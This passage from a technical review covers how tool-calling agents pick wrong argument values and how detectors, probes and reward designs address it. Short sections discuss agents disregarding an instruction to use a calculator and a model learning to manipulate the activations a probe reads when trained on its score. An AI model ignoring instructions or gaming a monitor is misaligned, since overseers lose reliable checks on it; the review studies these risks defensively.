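Comparing one pair of requests is not enough, because a model's calls also vary when the request stays the same. A fair test would run each version several times and compare the changes between versions with this ordinary variation. The test can still miss an error, because it shows whether an argument responds to the right words but not whether its value is correct. For example, if the agent chose the Sales employee for "Legal" and the Legal employee for "Sales", only the recipient would change, but both messages would go to the wrong person.

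Researchers have built most of the materials for such a test but have used them for other purposes. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) contains 300 pairs of requests to a network operator's agent, and each pair changes one or more settings and keeps the rest. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) uses single-value edits to simulate users who correct themselves, and a verifier rejects edits that add or remove other information. In *Don't Start What You Can't Finish* (2026), small edits change what the agent should do, for example by asking about a quarter missing from a table.

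Minimal pairs can also reveal what caused an error. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a function called randomNum with parameters named "max" and "min". A model usually took "max" as the upper limit of the result, but the code added the two values to get that limit. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake fell from 26 of 30 answers to 1 of 30. The model had evidently misunderstood the parameters' roles because of their names. None of this shows how well minimal pairs would work as a routine check before an agent acts, and each pair would require at least one extra run.

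### How many warnings are real

A detector with a good AUROC can still give mostly false alarms, because most calls are correct. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, 2% of them wrong, and a detector flags 90% of the wrong calls and 20% of the correct ones. It would flag 180 wrong calls and 1,960 correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calls | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Correct calls | 1,960 | 7,840 | 9,800 |
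| All calls | 2,140 | 7,860 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 2,140 flags are real, or about 8%. In general, if a share *e* of calls is wrong, and the detector flags a share *r* of wrong calls and *f* of correct ones, then:

share of flags that are real = *e* × *r* ÷ (*e* × *r* + (1 − *e*) × *f*)

If half the calls were wrong, as in some test sets, 82% of the same detector's flags would be right. For half its flags to be right when only 2% of calls are wrong, it could flag only 1.8% of the correct calls.

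The tool-call probes are worse than this hypothetical detector. Yeats and colleagues found that probes set to catch 90% of errors also flagged about 34% of correct calls in models with 70 billion parameters, and 50% to 60% in models with about 8 billion. If 2% of calls were wrong, about 5% of flagged calls would be actual errors in the larger models, and about 3% in the smaller ones.

Such a detector can still be useful for deciding when to ask the user. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a wrong email loses an hour and a question takes a minute. Without a detector, sending an email without asking loses an average of 2% of an hour, or 1.2 minutes. This is longer than a question takes, so the agent should ask every time, for a total of 10,000 minutes. With the invented detector, the agent asks about the 2,140 flagged emails and sends 20 wrong ones, for a total of 3,340 minutes. This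 assumes that the user always notices the error when asked, which becomes less likely if 92% of the questions are unnecessary.

The same detector is useless when mistakes waste little time. If opening the wrong file wastes two minutes, going ahead with a flagged call wastes about 10 seconds on average, much less than asking the user a question would.

A second check could reduce the false alarms. If it were as accurate as the first detector and their mistakes were independent, about 29% of the calls flagged by both would contain errors, but only 81% of all errors would be flagged by both. Their mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because an ambiguous name or a misleading description could easily cause both to fail.

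### Misunderstanding or disregard

None of these detectors can distinguish a model that misunderstood a request from one that disregarded it. The researchers labelled calls only as right or wrong, or by type of error. A wrong recipient would therefore get the same label whether the model chose it by mistake or disregarded the user's wishes. T-Lens gives reasons for its warnings, but these concern whether the tool fits and how uncertain the model is.

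A model can hold the right value in its activations and still fail to use it by mistake. So if a probe finds the right value but the output contains another, the model didn't necessarily disregard the request. The evidence comes from the experiment with name-task pairs, where the probe found the right task in about a third of the models' errors, even though the models had no apparent reason to give a wrong one. If the probe doesn't find the right value, a misunderstanding is more likely, but the probe may also have missed it.

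To detect disregard, researchers would need examples in which they know that the model understood the instruction and had a reason to ignore it. The agents that do arithmetic themselves despite an instruction to use a calculator may provide such examples. Researchers could keep the instruction the same and vary how long the calculator takes to use. If the agents obeyed more often when it was fast, they must have understood the instruction at least some of the time, and misunderstanding would be a poor explanation for the times they disobeyed.

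## Training models to bind arguments correctly

A detector leaves the model as it is, whereas training changes the model's weights so that it chooses wrong values less often. Many recent studies use *reinforcement learning*: the model attempts a request several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the better attempts more likely. A common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt's reward *r* with the mean *μ* and standard deviation *s* of the rewards in its group:

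advantage = (*r* − *μ*) ÷ *s*

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that request.

### Rewarding a call as a whole or in parts

The simplest reward is 1 for a call that matches the reference exactly and 0 for any other, so a message to the wrong Alex Chen scores the same as a call that deletes the translation.

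Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, scored the parts of a call separately. A request that needs one call earns up to one point for the tool name, up to one for the parameter names, and one for each correct value. They then rescale the total:

reward = 6 × (points earned ÷ points possible) − 3

For the earlier request to send document D0387 to E1042, the Alex Chen in Legal, the correct call earns four points out of four, for a reward of 3. Sending the document to E1024 in Sales instead earns three points, for a reward of 1.5.

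This formula can also reward a wrong tool. Suppose the office has another tool, with the same two parameters, that transfers ownership of a document. Calling that tool instead, with the correct values, also earns three points. *MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) prevents this with a gate. A call gets 0.4 for the right tool, another 0.3 only if the parameter names are also right, and another 0.3 only if all the values are right as well.

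| Call | Whole call | Separate parts | Parts with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything right | 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Right tool, wrong recipient | 0 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Right tool, both values wrong | 0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Wrong tool, right parameters and values | 0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Wrong tool, nothing in common | 0 | −3.0 | 0.0 |

The effect on training depends on the other attempts in the group. Suppose one attempt is correct, one has the wrong recipient, and two use an unrelated tool. With the whole-call reward, the three incorrect attempts each get an advantage of −0.58, so training discourages the wrong recipient as much as the wrong tool. If each part is rewarded separately, the attempts with the wrong tool get −0.98 and the attempt with the wrong recipient gets +0.70. The model learns to prefer the right tool, but it also becomes more likely to message the wrong Alex.

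If all four attempts use the right tool but only one has the right recipient, the correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58 under all three rewards, because dividing by the standard deviation removes differences in scale. Separate rewards therefore add nothing when the recipient is the only thing a model gets wrong, and they help most while it still makes several kinds of mistake.

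GRPO also doesn't identify which part of an attempt was wrong. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that, when the reward depends only on the final output, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. This does little harm in the last example, because the advantages of the parts that all four attempts share add up to zero. Attempts at longer jobs differ in many places, so the cancellation is less reliable. In the multi-turn training that *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes, tool calls were penalized for failures elsewhere in the run, and the share of calls that ran successfully declined.

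*SLCA-GRPO* (2026) calculates separate advantages for the tool calls and the final summary, and applies each only to its own tokens. A further step, so far only proposed, would be to give the recipient its own advantage, much as token-level training for output language targets the point where the language switches.

### What separate rewards improve

Qian and colleagues trained small models on 4,000 examples, then repeated the training with an all-or-nothing score for the tool calls. On the Berkeley leaderboard, separate scores did better in all three models they compared:

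- Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 46.2% with separate scores and 36.7% with the all-or-nothing score.
- Qwen2.5 3B scored 53.0% and 51.4%.
- Llama 3.2 3B scored 44.1% and 36.0%.

Much of the smallest model's gain came from avoiding irrelevant tools, which has little to do with argument values. It avoided them correctly 56% of the time with separate scores and 12% with the all-or-nothing score. On the leaderboard's synthetic calls, which are checked using a syntax tree, the difference was only 78.0% versus 76.4%. Llama improved more on those calls, from 52.0% to 74.4%.

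Liu and colleagues compared all three rewards on Qwen2.5 7B with the same training examples. They also tested a curriculum that selects examples near the model's current ability and some harder ones.

| Reward | API-Bank | Berkeley | API-Bank, with curriculum | Berkeley, with curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 62.5% | 42.0% | – | – |
| Whole call | 60.5% | 53.9% | 64.8% | 57.4% |
| Separate parts | 64.3% | 57.7% | 65.3% | 60.1% |
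| Parts with a gate | 66.7% | 59.6% | 72.2% | 62.9% |

Removing only the reward for values lowered the best API-Bank score from 72.2% to 69.5%. The whole loss came from the hardest of the three levels, where accuracy fell from 62.6% to 45.8%. But making values 60% of the reward gave 69.3%, the lowest score of the seven weightings tested.

*Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (2025) found the opposite. On single-turn Berkeley tasks, the model scored 84.8% when trained with a whole-call reward and 82.6% when it also got partial credit. The paper attributes this to partial credit encouraging the model to learn superficial cues. However, the partial credit was only for the format and the tool name, not for correct arguments, so it rewarded calls with the right tool and wrong values. The result therefore doesn't show that scoring values separately is a mistake.

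Other rewards have missed binding errors in less obvious ways. In *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), one part of the reward checked whether the model had completed each step by comparing only tool and parameter names. A call with the right names and entirely wrong values got full credit for that part, so the researchers added a bonus for matching values. *ToolLIFT* (2026) gives an argument no credit unless the model takes it from the right kind of source, either the conversation or an earlier tool's output. For values from the conversation, it then measures word overlap with the reference. "Alex Chen in Sales" would get 0.75 out of 1 when the correct value is "Alex Chen in Legal".

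Even after training, models get argument values wrong more often than tool or parameter names. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) gave values three times the weight of tool names. After ordinary GRPO training, Qwen2.5 7B scored 97.7% on tool names, 95.6% on parameter names and 76.9% on values. Their method, which stops the part of the reward that varies most from dominating the scaling, raised the score for values to 82.1%. The test set had only 80 examples, so the difference between the two methods is uncertain, but the gap between names and values is large for all three models they trained.

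### Predicting a wrong value before the model writes it

*Getting the Parameters Right* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) focuses only on argument values. In its audit of seven leading models, mentioned earlier, only 2.1% of failed calls broke the schema.

They then built ParamBench, a set of 1,022 tasks based on 81 tools for managing cloud networks. Some tasks come from the records of a working agent system and others are synthetic. Each task gives the model an instruction, the tool to call and the outputs of earlier calls. The model only has to fill in the parameters, and *exact match* counts a call as correct only if every value is right. A fixed rule assigns each task to the first level that fits:

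| Level | Structure of the parameters | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No nesting and no values from earlier calls | 102 |
| 2 | At most one level of nesting and one easily found value from an earlier call | 198 |
| 3 | At most two levels of nesting | 208 |
| 4 | At most three levels of nesting, and at least one parameter depends on another | 256 |
| 5 | Everything else | 258 |

In a level 5 example from ParamBench, the user asks for a database's performance between 3:00 and 9:00 Beijing time. The model has to take the database's ID from an earlier output, choose three metrics that fit the reported symptoms, and convert the times to UTC. Some failures on ParamBench therefore reflect a lack of ability rather than binding errors. The example's parameters also have no nesting, so it should be in level 3 or 4 under the published rule, and the levels may not be consistent.

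Yu and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict whether each value would be correct. The probe uses the activation *h* just before the model writes the value:

probability of a correct value = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

The probe's weights *w* and *b* were fitted on the model's responses to tasks with known answers, with each value labelled right or wrong. The probe's AUROC was 0.986, compared with 0.914 for the log-probability of the tokens. The best layer was about two-thirds of the way through the network.

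Yu and colleagues train a new probe for each dataset and model, and the probes performed much worse on NESTFUL, a set of linked tool calls, where AUROC fell to 0.770 for Qwen3 8B and 0.711 for Llama 3.1 8B. The probes may partly detect which parameters are usually hard, much as the compliance probe of Heo and colleagues may have detected constraint types. Comparing them with a baseline given only the parameter's name would show how much of the 0.986 comes from this.

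### Training on answers that pass the probe

Companies usually have many user requests but few expert-checked calls. Yu and colleagues use the probe to turn the unchecked requests into training data:

1. Fine-tune the model on the small set of checked calls.
2. Train a probe on this model, using the same checked calls.
3. Have the model write seven candidate calls for each unchecked request.
4. Average the probe's scores over the parameters of each candidate. Keep the best candidate if it passes a threshold, usually 0.9.
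5. Add these calls to the checked ones, and fine-tune the original model on the combined set.

The experiments covered five models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on ParamBench and six other benchmarks, and compared the probe with other ways of choosing among the model's own answers. The table shows average exact match.

| Training data | All seven benchmarks | ParamBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 12.1% |
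| Checked calls | 51.6% | 21.2% |
| Checked calls, plus all the model's own answers | 53.9% | 24.5% |
| Checked calls, plus answers with high log-probability | 44.2% | 20.8% |
| Checked calls, plus answers chosen by majority vote | 48.9% | 20.9% |
| Checked calls, plus answers that pass the probe | 59.6% | 30.3% |

The untrained base models often failed to write a well-formed set of parameters, so most of the jump from 19.7% to 51.6% is not an improvement in binding. The clearest evidence for the method is the 8-point gain from 51.6% to 59.6%. The probe-filtered models beat ordinary fine-tuning in all 35 combinations of model and benchmark. Adding the model's own answers contributed about 2 of the 8 points, and filtering them contributed about 6.

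The comparison with the other filters is less certain because some of those training runs collapsed. For example, choosing answers by log-probability lowered Llama's score on one benchmark from 72.8% to 1.9%. Such failures lower the averages but are weak evidence of how well log-probability identifies correct values. Most of the figures also come from a single training run.

The probe can also help when the model is in use. In *reranking*, the model writes 13 candidate calls, and the system uses the probe's scores to pick a whole call, combine values from several calls, or remove doubtful parameters, depending on the dataset. With Qwen3 8B, this raised ParamBench accuracy from 28.7% to 33.1%, but the average gain over all seven benchmarks was about 1 point. GPT-5.4, given three examples and no training, scored 41.3% on ParamBench.

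The gains may be small partly because the probe scores a value before the model writes it. If two candidates are identical up to the recipient, the probe gives that parameter the same score in both, even if the recipient is E1042 in one and E1024 in the other. It can flag a likely error in the recipient, but it can't distinguish between the two numbers. On ParamBench, the probe has more information to distinguish candidates because the model writes out some reasoning first, so they can differ before the first value.

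### Pairs of calls that differ in one argument

A more direct way to teach binding is to show the model a correct call next to one with a single wrong value. *When2Call* (2025) makes such pairs by changing values in a correct call or removing required parameters. It combines them with pairs that teach a model when to call a tool, ask a question or decline, so its results don't isolate the effect of the changed values.

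Standard preference training can go wrong on pairs that match a correct tool call with an altered, incorrect copy. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) used a model to add specific errors to correct calls, then trained on the resulting pairs with DPO. The training signal nearly vanished, and the probability of the correct token tended to fall.

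This can happen because DPO rewards a higher ratio between the probabilities of the two calls, not a higher probability of the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct number, E1042, a probability of 60% and E1024 a probability of 30%. If training lowers these to 50% and 1%, the ratio rises from 2 to 50, which lowers the DPO loss. But the model now writes some other number 49% of the time, up from 10%.

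Pairs can also come from mistakes that models make. *TOUMAII* (2026) has 4.5 million pairs in which small models wrote the rejected calls, with errors such as missing arguments, wrong values and wrong tool names. These mistakes are more realistic than invented ones, but the two calls in a pair may differ in several ways at once.

For longer tasks, *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compares failed and successful runs of the same task and builds a preference pair at the step where they diverge. This focuses training on the first decision that differed, which could be the choice of a wrong recipient. The final dataset had only 161 pairs. The first version's training prompts lacked planning information that the agent had when it ran, and performance got worse.

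All these methods could teach a model surface cues. If Alex Chen in Legal is the right recipient in most of the training data, the model can learn to choose E1042 without using the department. A possible remedy is to use each pair of calls twice, once with a request for "Legal", where E1042 is correct and E1024 is wrong, and once with a request for "Sales", where the reverse is true. A model that always chose the same number would then be wrong half the time. This would turn the minimal pairs from the previous section into training data, but it remains a proposal.

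### Training a model to ask

If the request doesn't contain the value, the model should learn to ask for it. Several recent methods reward this in different ways:

- *When and What to Ask* (2026) rewards correct answers and well-targeted questions, and penalises answers that come too early.
- *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) uses one reward for deciding when to ask and another for how much the question helps to recover the missing fact. In its example, a user asks for a figure from a table that covers both 2018 and 2019, and the model has to ask which year.
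- *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) trains an agent to ask only if the answer should reduce uncertainty about the user's goal and lead to a better tool call.

A model can learn to weigh the burden of a question against the harm of a wrong call, as in the earlier rule, only if its training data includes both clear and incomplete requests. If every request lacks a value, asking is always right, so training never discourages the model from asking about clear requests too. Tests can have the same problem, so *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs each request that lacks a parameter with a version that the agent should carry out, which exposes unnecessary questions. Similar pairs would be useful in training, since the confidence gate of Suresh Babu and Indukuri interrupted 60% of the runs in which there was a right target to find.

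Some of this behaviour may appear without specific training. When a user wanted a cinema ticket but gave neither the film's name nor the date, one of Qian and colleagues' models, trained with separate rewards, asked for both. They chose this single example to illustrate the model's behaviour, so it doesn't show how often the model asks when it should.

### New tools and domains

The ParamBench gains carried over to new tools in the same domain. Yu and colleagues trained on 57 of the 81 tools and tested on the other 24, so the rise from 21.2% to 30.3% is for tools the models had not seen in training. For each other domain, they trained again on that domain's data.

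Training on one collection of tool calls can make a model worse on another. In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO in six Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Half of the GRPO reward depended on the arguments. For supervised fine-tuning they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

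When the training and test data came from the same collection, fine-tuning was best in 15 of 18 cases. When they came from different collections, GRPO was best in 29 of 54 cases, but its average lead over fine-tuning was less than one point. Either method could sharply lower accuracy on a different collection. Fine-tuning on the Glaive collection lowered the smallest model's accuracy on the xLAM collection from 66.0% to 45.5%, while GRPO on the same data raised it to 70.9%. In the 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO on a third collection lowered xLAM accuracy from 76.6% to 41.4%, while fine-tuning left it almost unchanged.

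These results conflict with those of Qian and colleagues, whose models did much better with GRPO than with fine-tuning. Laskar and colleagues point out that the earlier work did not systematically compare GRPO with a matched method like LoRA. In their test, LoRA beat full fine-tuning on all three collections, for example by 88.0% to 80.4% on xLAM.

Training on a mixture of all three collections was the safest choice, producing a model that scored within 1 to 5 points of the best specialised model on each. Each call was scored only as a whole, so the results don't show whether the models carried over their ability to choose values or just the expected format.

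Varied data may also help a model rely less on names it has memorised. Qian and colleagues randomised the tool and parameter names in a quarter of their training examples, which forced the models to use the descriptions. Multi-turn tasks could vary recipients, files and dates in the same way, so that the correct value changes between runs while the task stays the same, but this too is untested.

### Training on a detector's judgement

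Using a detector to train a model can make the detector less reliable. The ParamBench probe has remained reliable so far. When trained on one version of the model, it still had an AUROC of 0.982 on the next. But Yu and colleagues used the probe for only one round of training, and only to decide which answers to keep.

Even careful filtering lets some errors through. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are wrong, and the filter accepts 80% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. About 2.6% of the accepted answers would be wrong. These are the wrong answers that the probe rates most likely to be correct, and the model would learn them as if they were. If the same probe later reranks the model's calls, it will probably miss the same errors, and further rounds of training could make them more common.

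The danger would be greater if training directly rewarded a high probe score, because the model could learn to change the activations the probe reads without choosing better values. One precaution would be to keep a second probe and a set of expert-checked calls out of training. If the first probe's scores rose but accuracy on the checked calls did not, the model would have learned to manipulate the probe.
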